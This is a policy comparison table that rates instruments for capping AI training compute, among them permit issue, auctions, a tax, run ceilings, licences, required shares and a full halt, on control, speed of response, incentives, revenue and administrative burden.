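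| Instrument | Control of the yearly total | Control of the largest run | Speed of response | Incentive before the binding date | Revenue | Administrative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance issue | Strong, but weaker if holders can save or borrow | None without a separate ceiling | Slow unless the terms allow suspension or shrinking | Investors gain if the limit arrives; developers may still rush to train | None if free; low if sold while buyers doubt the limit | High: audits, a register and records kept for years |
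| Yearly auctions | Strong | None without a separate ceiling | Up to a year, or three months with quarterly sales | Rush to train; nobody holds a stake in the limit | High, about 2 billion dollars in year 2 | High: audits and regular auctions |
| Tax | Weak, since developers choose the amount | None | Slow if a legislature sets the rate | Rush to train before the tax starts | About the same as an auction, but less predictable | Medium: tax offices exist, but someone must measure compute |
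| Ceiling per run | None | Strong | Fast with emergency powers | Rush to finish very large models | None | Medium for a simple ceiling, very high for the MIRI draft |
| Licences | Only if the regulator keeps count | Strong | Fast | Rush to train before applications begin | Fees at most | Very high: experts review every large run |
| Required shares | Indirect, and weaker as companies add chips | Weak | Fast once auditors are in place | Stockpiling of training data | None | High: auditors inside each company |
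| Full halt | Very strong at declared sites | Very strong at declared sites | No delay for new dangers, but restarting takes time | The strongest reason to rush | None | Low per site, but high for finding hidden sites |
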